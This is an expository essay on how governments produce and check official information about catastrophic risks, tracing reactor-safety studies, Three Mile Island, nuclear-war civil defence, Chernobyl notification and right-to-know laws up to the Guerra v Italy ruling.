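# Public information about catastrophic risks: how governments produce it and how its accuracy is checked

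## What official information about catastrophic risks is and why policy depends on it

Governments, regulators and international bodies tell the public about catastrophic risks such as a reactor meltdown, a pandemic on the scale of 1918, an asteroid strike, or the collapse of power grids or financial systems. They publish estimates of how likely such events are and how bad they could be, warn the public when one seems near, and report what they are doing about the risks. Other officials, voters and companies act on these statements, although the events are so rare that hardly anyone can check the statements against experience. Attempts to keep the statements accurate run from the reactor studies of the 1950s to the AI laws of 2026, and most of the checks now in use were introduced after an official statement proved unreliable.

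A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that kills or harms very many people or destroys essential systems. There is no agreed threshold for "very many", and lawmakers have chosen very different ones. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which applies to companies that train the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill specifies that the damage must arise from a single incident. The US Congress set a higher threshold in its 2022 additions to the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, which define a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Congress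 also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic risk to four of its committees within a year, and every ten years after that.

Official risk communication is what a government, regulator or other public body tells the public about a danger. Specialists often use "risk communication" more broadly. The US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) reserves the term for a two-way exchange among individuals, groups and institutions, and uses "risk message" for what an organisation sends out, such as a press release, a brochure or the public explanation of a decision. Official risk communication consists mostly of these messages, but it becomes an exchange when outsiders question a message and get it changed.

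### Four kinds of statement

Officials make four kinds of statement about catastrophes, and "accurate" means something different for each.

A probability estimate puts a number, or a word that stands for a number, on the chance of an event in a given period. The test of such estimates is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so events given a 10% chance should occur about one time in ten. Calibration applies to a set of estimates, so an official who gives an event a 10% chance may have been right even if it happens. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since a forecaster who quotes the long-run average every year is calibrated but doesn't identify the years when the risk is higher. An estimate can also mislead people who don't notice its assumptions. Australian health authorities put men's risk of cancer by the age of 85 at 1 in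 2, but *Cancer Risk Messages* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2018) points out that this figure assumes people die of nothing else, and so overstates men's actual risk.

A planning scenario describes an event that officials want to be ready for. It is usually a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of a risk after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. The scenario is wrong if events could not unfold as described, or if planners excluded something as extreme that was quite plausible. A mild outcome does not prove it wrong, because it is not a forecast.

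A warning tells people that a danger may be close and usually asks them to act. It is accurate if the evidence at the time supported the chance of harm it conveyed, even if the event never comes. If one in five undersea earthquakes of a certain kind caused a tsunami, four in five warnings would be false alarms, but clearing the beach might still be right every time. Three days after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, the Indian government warned that aftershocks might cause another wave. Thousands of people went to higher ground, no wave came, and newspapers reported panic. Sandman and Lanard (2005), in *Tsunami Risk Communication*, call it a damaging fallacy to judge a precaution by whether it turned out to be needed.

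A reassurance tells people that a danger is small, under control or past. It is false when it presents the danger as smaller or better controlled than the evidence supports. The test is again the evidence, so a reassurance can be false even if no disaster ever happens. False reassurances are the hardest of the four to catch because they don't call for any action and rare events usually don't happen.

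One document can contain more than one kind of information. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices issued a joint statement on encryption, the mathematics that protects bank logins and private messages. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They assessed that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts told businesses there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they should still switch quickly. Some of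 the confusion came from the agencies' wording, which could describe a threat that is immediate but narrow, or one that is widespread but some years off, and they gave no probability for either.

### Why policy needs reliable figures

Officials cannot protect a country against everything, so they have to rank dangers, and the ranking depends on risk estimates. A measure that costs 100 million a year and prevents a loss of 10 billion is worth buying if the yearly probability of the loss is above 1%. If the true probability is 2%, the expected loss is 200 million a year, twice the cost of the measure. But if the published figure is 0.5%, the expected loss appears to be only 50 million, and a careful finance ministry will reject the measure. The ministry has reasoned correctly from a wrong figure, and the country is on average 100 million a year worse off. If instead the true probability is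 0.5% and the published figure is 2%, the ministry will pay 100 million a year to avoid an expected loss of 50 million.

In this example, an error does harm only if it moves the published probability across the 1% break-even point. A published 5% would have led to the same purchase as the true 2%. But ministries seldom consider one measure alone, and when several compete for a fixed budget, overstating one danger takes money from measures against other dangers. The calculation also treats a loss of 10 billion as ten times as bad as a loss of 1 billion. For a loss from which a country might not recover, the break-even probability is lower, and estimates of such low probabilities are the least reliable.

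Williams and colleagues make the same argument about private choices. They argue that people misdirect money and effort when a published figure leads them to think their cancer risk is high but they never get cancer, or to think it is low but they do. Their historical example is the X-raying of pregnant women. Scientists had assumed that doses below some threshold were harmless. In the 1950s Alice Stewart found evidence that no such threshold existed, but three decades passed before the public message was that the practice should stop. Williams and colleagues argue from first principles and do not measure the loss, but their argument assumes little more than that people respond to what they hear.

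Voters also need the figures, because they are supposed to judge whether officials chose well. They cannot say whether spending 100 million a year was prudent or wasteful without knowing roughly what danger it averted. The National Research Council committee said that the free flow of information follows from the idea of an informed electorate, and added that suppressing information usually fails in the longer run.

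Households and firms do much of the preparing themselves when they decide where to build, what to insure and what to store. They need information about risks to do this, and from 1986 legislators made providing some of it a legal duty. But in a 2022 survey reported in the OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, only 17 of 27 governments said they gave companies information about risks to their operations. All but one of the 27 had assessed a pandemic as a critical risk before COVID-19. Twenty-one had shared the results with officials across government, but only 11 had shared them with voluntary organisations, on which national pandemic plans relied. The OECD suggests that wider circulation might have led someone to ask whether the assessments understated the impact. This can't be tested, but the survey gives it some support, because 21 governments had considered influenza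 as the source of a pandemic and only 7 had considered a coronavirus.

Good information does not guarantee good policy. PreventionWeb's *How can governments prepare for and manage high impact risks* summarises a University of Auckland report that attributes most inaction to judgement, communication and political incentives, since governments can usually identify the hazards. The report still recommends that governments publish a list of major national risks, partly because responsibility for these risks is spread so widely across the state that no one in particular is accountable for neglecting them.

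### Objections to telling the public

Fear of causing panic has long been a reason to withhold information about risks. Thailand's meteorological department knew of the earthquake of 26 December 2004 about an hour before the first waves arrived. Its staff discussed whether the sea might be disturbed, but they issued no national warning. According to press reports quoted by Sandman and Lanard, the department feared being accused of spreading panic and hurting tourism, and one of its seismologists said that a warning of a possible tsunami would make people "panic very much". According to the sociologist Lee Clarke, utility representatives at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant kept the seriousness of the accident even from government officials, to ease panic.

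The usual reply is that the fear of panic is mistaken. In *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019) cite case studies and literature reviews that found panic to be rare in disasters, and a large body of evidence that survivors help one another. Some evacuations have nonetheless been selfish and uncoordinated. Drury, Carter and colleagues also report that people grow more anxious when they feel they lack information. The Thai decision is well documented, but it is much less certain how often the fear of panic changes what officials elsewhere tell people. In *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026) reviewed 21 studies of how such beliefs affect emergency services, 14 of which dealt with belief in panic. They concluded that these beliefs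 restrict the flow of information, but only one of the 21 studies compared the choices of people who held the beliefs with those of people who did not. Clarke and Chess (2008) argue in *Elites and Panic* that those in authority may cause panic or panic themselves, but they describe their case as "evocative, not definitive".

A related worry is that speaking frankly about uncertain dangers will cause many costly false alarms. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, reviewed 88 cases in which critics alleged that governments had regulated a danger that proved not to exist. According to Irish Environment, only four were false alarms, including the US response to swine flu and the restrictions on saccharin. In about a third the danger was real, and in the rest it was still unclear or the critics had framed the risk badly.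 The critics' list was therefore poor, but the 88 cases were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often warnings in general are false alarms.

Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because some facts about a danger would help an attacker. The proportion of governments sharing information on terrorist threats even with the operators of power and water systems fell from 17 of 36 in 2016 to 9 of 27 in 2022. Defenders of openness generally answer that officials can publish the size of a danger and the steps to take, withhold the method, and let independent experts see the rest. The encryption warning of December 2026 met that standard in part. The agencies named the remedy, but Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, noted that the NSA specified neither the systems affected nor the nature of the discoveries. Martin (2026),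 in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the British agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had learned of the discovery through classified channels. He called it new and valid, said there was "no immediate threat", and would not name the algorithms. Two days before the American statement, the AI company Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on some of the newer methods, after first showing it to a panel of outside cryptographers, as Matishak and Martin reported. Readers could compare the panel's judgement of that result with the company's, but for the official warning they had to rely on Whitehouse and the agencies.

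The last objection is that the numbers can contain value judgements that readers do not notice. The California threshold treats 51 serious injuries as equivalent to a billion dollars of property damage, an equivalence chosen by legislators rather than derived by statisticians. The 10 billion in the example above may include a price on lives, and a ministry that chose a higher price would find the same measure worth buying at a lower probability. The usual response is to publish the assumptions with the result and involve affected people before the decision. The National Research Council committee recommended openness about disagreement among experts and early discussion with outside groups, but it did not expect these steps to end controversy. Knowing exactly how an agency weighed lives against money may make people object more strongly.

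### Why outcomes seldom expose an error

Suppose officials put the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 1%, and critics put it at 3%. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without the catastrophe is 0.99^10, or 0.90, using the official figure and 0.97^10, or 0.74, using the critics' figure. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally plausible should, after ten such years, give the official one a probability of 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.74), or 55%. It would take about 113 years without the catastrophe for the evidence to favour the official figure by ten to one.

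Even a catastrophe would not settle how likely it had been. If annual risks of 1% and 3% had seemed equally plausible, a single occurrence would move the odds to three to one in favor of 3%, and officials could still fairly say that they had been unlucky. In the earlier example, a government that publishes a risk of 0.5% a year when the true figure is 2% has an 82% chance of getting through a decade without an event that would cast doubt on its estimate. Waiting for a longer record does not solve the problem, because the event may come first. Writers on AI risk call this the evidence dilemma.

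Analysts can check probability forecasts against outcomes when they have many similar cases. If a forecaster gives each of a thousand separate events a 1% chance, about ten should happen, and thirty would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. Weather services can test their calibration this way. For catastrophes, analysts can sometimes test parts of an estimate, such as how often a valve fails or small floods occur. But they need a model to get from those figures to the probability of a meltdown or a great flood, and the small events do not test that model.

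Checking is largely limited to how officials reached the statement. The most common method is peer review, in which experts who did not write a report examine it before or after publication. Reviewers can find an arithmetic error, a route to disaster that the model omits, or a summary that is more reassuring than the chapters behind it. They cannot foresee the future any better than the authors can, and a mistaken assumption that both share will probably survive the review. The value of a review therefore depends heavily on who picks the reviewers and whether the authors have to answer them in public. Outsiders who were not picked as reviewers can do the same work if they can see the evidence. In the OECD's survey, 8 of the 27 governments made the evidence behind their assessments of critical risks public, 11 did so in part, and 6 did not.

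## 1957 to 1983: official figures on reactor accidents and nuclear war

In 1957 the US Congress was drafting the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay part of the damage from a reactor accident, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how large the damage could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear programmes, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory for an estimate. In a study usually called WASH-740, Brookhaven analysed an accident in which a reactor loses its cooling water while the emergency cooling and the containment building also fail. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. No commercial nuclear plant was running yet, so there was no record from which to estimate how likely such an accident was. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC polled experts, settled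 on about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

The study was candid, but opponents of nuclear power quoted the deaths and left out the probability, and a later AEC chairman called it an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC commissioned estimates of the probability of a major accident to put this figure in context. One contractor concluded only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, was between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC's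 regulatory staff considered them useless.

The AEC did not publish the update. It turned down a request from Senator Mike Gravel and released the work only in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. For about eight years, the only official casualty figure available to the public was one the AEC knew was out of date because of its own newer work.

### Promoting and regulating the same industry

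Congress had given the AEC two jobs in 1954: encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. An honest figure for accident risk helped with licensing but could damage the effort to encourage the industry. Wellock, the official historian of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, draws on a notebook that Tom Murley, an AEC staff member, kept while the commissioners debated a new study in 1972 and 1973. The general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, did not want it to cover the consequences of accidents until its probabilities were convincing, and said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He also had the staff add a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts. The commissioners fully approved the study in May 1973, after its director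 roughly estimated the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. This ended the conflict in law, but the unfinished study and its staff moved to the new agency, along with the section Ramey had wanted.

### How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the risk

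The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. American commercial reactors of the kind he studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so his team based its estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves and on errors by maintenance workers.

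They combined these failure rates with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and runs forward in time, branching at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. If the failures are independent, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces its possible causes. The study's example is the loss of electricity to the safety systems, which need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either current is enough to cause the failure, so the analyst adds the two probabilities to get 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities.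 If the grid is down one time in 50 and the diesels fail one time in 20, the probability of losing alternating current is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. Suppose a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the power then fails 2 times in 1,000. This path leads to a meltdown with a probability of 0.001 × 0.002, or 2 in a million per reactor-year. If the power works but the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that path adds about 10 in a million. The total is about 12 in a million, or one meltdown in about 83,000 reactor-years.

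The multiplication is the weak point, because it assumes that the grid and the diesels fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the calculation leaves out a 1% chance that a single event, such as a fire or a flood, has knocked out both. Including it raises the probability of losing power from 0.002 to 0.012 and nearly doubles the total, from 12 to 22 in a million, although every component is as reliable as before. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid and the tsunami it caused flooded the diesels. Rasmussen's team spent much of their effort looking for such common causes, but they acknowledged that nobody could prove a tree complete.

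The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. Its 1974 draft had put the figure at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times the probability that had reassured the commissioners a year earlier. The main contributors were small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, rather than the large pipe break that regulators had designed against. The method therefore constrained its sponsor, an agency that had wanted reassurance and got a less reassuring figure, but it did not constrain the accompanying summary in the same way.

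### What the Executive Summary told the public

Most readers saw only the 12-page Executive Summary. It put the chance that someone living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for car accidents. It also said that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. In its best-known comparison, 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people as a meteorite was to kill that many by hitting an American town, about one chance in a million per year.

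According to a footnote, these comparisons counted only people who would die soon after the accident. Cancers were listed in a separate table, which gave 170 extra cases a year, most of them over a few decades, for an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year. If that rate lasted 30 years, the total would be about 5,000. With 100 reactors, the probability of such an accident is one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the meteorite figure. Yet the charts counted it as fewer than ten deaths. The summary was right that the increase would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers a year that the exposed population would have anyway, but 5,000 extra cancers would still not be a small consequence.

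The casualty figures also assumed that people would evacuate at speeds taken from other kinds of emergency. The notes under the charts gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five either way. The AEC's own regulatory staff had objected to this treatment of uncertainty in comments on the draft (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). They agreed that the risk was very low and thought the meltdown figure was too high, but they said that the study had asserted the uncertainty of its final results "without any calculational basis being given". They also thought that it had dismissed severe earthquakes too quickly.

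The NRC issued the final report in October 1975. In the press release, the NRC's chairman called the report "a soundly based and impressive work", and the agency said the study team had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments. Two months later Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act. The AEC had begun the study to inform that decision.

### The Lewis review

Outside critics complained about the summary and about how the authors had handled their comments, but they could not make the NRC reply. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the agency, had that power. After he wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, it set up a review group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The other six members came from two national laboratories, the electricity industry's research institute, the Environmental Protection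 Agency, Princeton and the California Institute of Technology. The group included both critics and defenders of the study. One member, Robert Budnitz, took a senior post at the NRC a month before the group reported, which is a reason for some caution about its independence, although its report criticised the NRC.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the Reactor Safety Study a conscientious effort and judged its basic method sound. They could not tell whether its estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that it had greatly understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

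Reviewers can tell that a margin of error is too narrow without knowing which way the estimate is wrong, because the width of the margin depends on data and statistical methods that they can inspect. Lewis and his colleagues found too little data and some statistical methods that were wrong. They also found errors in both directions. Weak treatment of failures with a common cause made reactors look safer than they were, while cautious assumptions borrowed from licensing practice and the failure to allow for operators who improvise made them look more dangerous. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had illustrated both common-cause failure and improvisation, since it disabled several safety systems at once and the operators still kept the fuel cool by other means.

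An uncertainty factor of five around an estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor per year gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. If the proper factor were 50, the range would reach one in 400, and a fleet of 100 reactors would have up to a one in four chance of a meltdown every year. The review did not propose 50 or any other number. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by operating experience. By 1978 the largest reactors had run for roughly 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which can rule out only rates above about one in 100 per reactor per year. Writers on particle colliders later gave a formula for a related problem, the chance that the argument behind a risk figure is itself flawed.

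Lewis and colleagues found that the authors had sometimes evaded or ignored sound criticisms during peer review, and that the report was so hard to follow that reviewers could not trace a calculation through it. They also blamed the critics, writing that "peer comment" had come to mean anything that anybody sent in, so good criticisms were lost among the bad, and part of the NRC's staff had retreated into a "siege mentality". They concluded that the Executive Summary described the report poorly. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been attached to the report.

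### The withdrawal of January 1979

The NRC replied on 18 January 1979. The policy statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to three congressional subcommittees, accepted the findings and set out what the agency would do:

- It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary.
- It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, called proper peer review fundamental to sound technical decisions, and promised to make it part of all its risk assessments.
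- It accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically, and said that it did not regard the estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable.
- It began a review of its letters and public statements that had relied on the study, and undertook to correct them where necessary.
- It told its staff to go on using those parts of the study that had adequate data behind them, and supported wider use of the method in regulation.

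The agency instructed staff to send the Lewis report and the policy statement to every known recipient of the original study, in the United States and abroad, and to hand out further copies of the study only with both documents enclosed. Anyone comparing nuclear risks with others had to show how wide the uncertainty was. Few official corrections make such an effort to reach the original's readers, but the study's summary had already circulated with the agency's praise for more than three years.

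The NRC had already checked where the study had affected its decisions. Stephen Lewis (1979), an agency lawyer and not the Lewis who chaired the review, sent the results to a licensing appeal board in March. The staff had found many mentions of the study but only three matters that needed reconsideration. They also admitted that most of the agency's letters on the subject did not properly state the uncertainty, and that this could have eased concerns about specific safety problems without good reason. One engineer argued that reliance on the study had led to faulty decisions and misinformed Congress. The staff were judging their own work, so their survey cannot settle that disagreement.

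### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, among the most important. Lewis and colleagues had warned six months earlier that the NRC was not giving such accidents enough attention in its research and regulation. WASH-1400's estimate of the probability of a core melt is harder to judge. It implied a 1.5% chance of one in 300 reactor-years, or about 7% at the top of its stated range, so the accident made the higher estimates more credible.

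During the accident, officials also had to speak before anyone knew the facts, a problem that better peer review could not solve. On the first morning, the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, assured the state that everything was under control. By the afternoon, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor had told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had led him to believe. The public's radiation exposure turned out to be small, but the company did not have the evidence for its assurance when it gave it.

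Two days later, officials made the opposite error and overstated the danger. A helicopter measured a high radiation level directly above the plant's vent, and NRC staff near Washington mistook it for a reading from where people lived and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh eventually advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left. Hendrie told his fellow commissioners that he and the governor were like "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Over the weekend, NRC staff feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and news agencies reported this. Outside specialists then pointed out that the oxygen needed for an explosion could not build up there.

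President Carter had by then sent Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, to the site, and the White House made him the main source of technical information. Reporters found him much more reliable, partly because he could see the plant's data and admitted what he did not know. The presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded in October 1979 that official sources had often been confused or ignorant of the facts, and that the news coverage reflected this. It criticised both the company and the NRC for lacking an adequate plan to inform the public.

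### British advice on surviving a nuclear war

British official estimates of the effects of nuclear war also came from a department with an interest in the results. The Home Office was responsible for civil defence, which makes sense only if enough people would survive an attack to benefit from it. In 1980 it published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet it had meant to issue only when war seemed close. The booklet told families to stay at home and build an inner refuge from doors and bags of earth in a room away from outside walls. It also told them to store food and water for 14 days and wait for the radioactive dust, or fallout, to decay.

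The British Medical Association asked its Board of Science and Education to examine the medical effects of nuclear war and the value of civil defence. The board took evidence from the Home Office and from Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, a group of researchers who opposed nuclear weapons. The Home Office's casualty estimates were considerably lower than the group's estimates for similar attacks. In its 1983 report, *The Medical Effects of Nuclear War*, the association judged the group's figures more realistic. It concluded that the National Health Service could not cope with the casualties of even a single one-megaton bomb on a British city.

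Most of the gap came from a few assumptions: how many people a given blast pressure would kill, how many would be in the open and suffer burns, how much radiation a person could survive, and how well a house would keep radiation out. An example with invented figures shows the effect of the last assumption. Suppose fallout would give someone standing outside 3,000 rads over two weeks, and that 450 rads kills about half of those exposed. A family follows the booklet exactly and shelters at home. If the house is intact and cuts the dose to a fifteenth, they receive 200 rads, which most people survive. If the blast has broken the windows and stripped the roof, the house may cut the dose only to a fifth, and they receive 600 rads, which kills most people.

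The figures therefore depended on whether blast and fallout would strike the same houses and whether people would have the warning and materials to prepare. Neither side could test its assumptions properly, because the only nuclear attacks on cities had involved bombs of a fiftieth of a megaton or less, on Japanese houses and without effective warning. The independent scientists had a cause to promote, so the medical association's judgement carried weight mainly because it had heard both sides and had no civil defence programme to protect. Its finding about hospitals also depended less on the dispute, because even the Home Office's lower figures meant far more burned and injured people than the health service could treat.

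### Official study of nuclear war in 2025 and 2026

The United Nations published its last broad study of the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In November 2024, a committee of the General Assembly voted 144 to 3 for a new one, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against. China voted in favour and the United States abstained. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December.

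The UN Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 scientists from government nominations and a public call, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. They serve as individuals and do not represent their countries. The General Assembly resolution *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* requires them to work free of political influence and on the basis of scientific peer review. They must also say where scientists agree and where more research is needed, the kind of statement about uncertainty that Lewis found missing from the reactor summary. In October 2025, the panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told governments that one working group covers blast, fire, radiation and climate, a second covers people, farming and ecosystems, and a third covers knock-on failures in economies, government and infrastructure (*Briefing by Prof.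 Ana María Cetto*, 2025). British civil defence planners had made little attempt to estimate these knock-on failures.

The UN panel held a public consultation in New York in April 2026. Civil society groups there asked for transparency and regular contact with the scientists, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*. The panel also had a session scheduled in Geneva in September, and it will report to the General Assembly in 2027. In the United States, the National Academies published a separate study of the environmental effects in 2025, commissioned by Congress.

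## 1986 to 2000: legal duties to inform the public, and the BSE inquiry

An accident much worse than the one at Three Mile Island destroyed reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. Officials at Three Mile Island had given the public information from the first day, though it was confused. The Soviet government made no public announcement for almost three days. It evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat, home to nearly 50,000 people, on the afternoon of 27 April, but did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. After ruling out a leak of their own, the Swedes asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences, which gave no radiation levels or advice.

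Advice would have helped, because the fallout contained iodine-131, which passes into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. Half of it decays every eight days, leaving a sixteenth after 32 days, so a family that avoided fresh local milk for a month would have escaped most of the danger from the iodine. Many families kept drinking the milk. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or adolescents, and the United Nations' radiation scientists attributed a large share of them to contaminated milk.

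### The Early Notification Convention

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It covers all reactors, fuel and waste plants, the transport of radioactive material, and radioactive power sources in spacecraft. It applies when an accident could send enough radioactive material across a border to matter for safety in another state. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the Agency and the states that may be affected, giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then promptly add what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather and its own protective measures. The convention came into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, because only three states had to accept it outright. The United Nations treaty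 series (1986) lists Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway as doing so on the first day. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the convention has 136 parties, including organisations such as the World Health Organization.

States owe this duty to other governments and the Agency, so a state can comply without telling its own citizens anything. "Forthwith" has no limit in hours, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether the release could matter abroad. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its plants was the source, and no government reported a release that could explain it. The amounts over Europe were too small to endanger health, so it is arguable whether any state had a duty to report.

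Prompt notification also does not guarantee a correct account. In August 1986 Soviet experts gave a conference in Vienna a long and unexpectedly frank description of the Chernobyl accident. They blamed the operators and left out a serious design fault: inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power. The Agency's safety advisers largely accepted this version that year. In 1992, after more evidence had come out, they revised it and gave the design much more of the blame.

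### Duties to tell people who live near a hazard

European governments had already accepted a duty to inform residents about chemical plants. In July 1976 a factory near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, and the authorities took more than two weeks to begin moving people out. The European Community's Seveso Directive of 1982 required governments to make sure that people near the most hazardous plants knew the safety measures and what to do in an accident. A 1988 amendment made clear that residents should receive this information without having to ask, and that the authorities should repeat and update it. The current directive, from 2012, also requires them to keep it permanently available online.

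In the United States, the stimulus for these legal duties was a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. The following August, the company had a smaller leak at Institute, West Virginia. *Problems of Risk Communication*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1989 report, uses this accident to show why companies say too little when the choice is theirs. Communication specialists usually advise a company to release everything it knows as fast as it can, while its lawyers advise it to release as little as possible, because anything it says may be used against it in court.

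In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to immediately report accidental releases of listed chemicals to state and local emergency bodies. Companies must also file inventories of the hazardous substances they hold, and many factories have to report how much of each toxic chemical they release in a year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes these annual figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

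The Act does less to ensure that the figures are accurate. A company that has no measurements may submit a reasonable estimate, and the Act does not require any monitoring beyond what other laws require. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared reported emissions with readings from the agency's own air monitors, and found that the monitors did not always show the large falls that companies reported. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had an unusual pattern of first digits, a possible sign of careless or invented numbers. The comparison with monitor readings was possible only because the chemicals could be measured independently, which cannot be done for the probability of an explosion.

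A 1990 law required chemical plants to describe their worst-case releases, including how many people each could reach. In 1999, Congress restricted public access to these descriptions after security officials warned that terrorists could use an online list of them to choose targets.

The Aarhus Convention, which European governments adopted in Denmark in June 1998, has the broadest duty to warn. When there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, whether from human activity or natural causes, public authorities must immediately give the people who may be affected all the information the authorities hold that could help those people prevent or reduce the harm. The clause does not let authorities withhold a warning for fear of panic, as Thai meteorologists did in 2004. But it covers only imminent threats, so it does little for someone who wants to know the chance of a pandemic in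 the next 20 years. It also covers only information that authorities already hold, so an authority that never studied a danger has nothing to send.

### A duty to inform from the rights to life and private life

In Europe, residents whose governments have not told them about a hazard have been able to complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The first important case, *Guerra and Others v Italy* (1998), came from 40 women who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory near Manfredonia. An explosion there in 1976 had released arsenic compounds and put 150 people in hospital. Italy's law implementing the Seveso Directive classed the factory as high-risk and required the authorities to tell residents about the hazards and the emergency plan. The authorities had still not done so when the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994.

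The women relied mainly on freedom of expression, which includes a right to receive information. The judges rejected this argument because that right bars a government from blocking what others want to tell people but does not oblige it to collect and distribute information itself. They found for the women under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The women complained that Italy had failed to act, not that it had interfered in their lives, but the judges held that Article 8 can also require a state to act. Severe pollution can affect people's well-being and their enjoyment of their homes, and the women had lacked the information they needed to judge the risk of staying. Each received 10 million lire, about €5,200.

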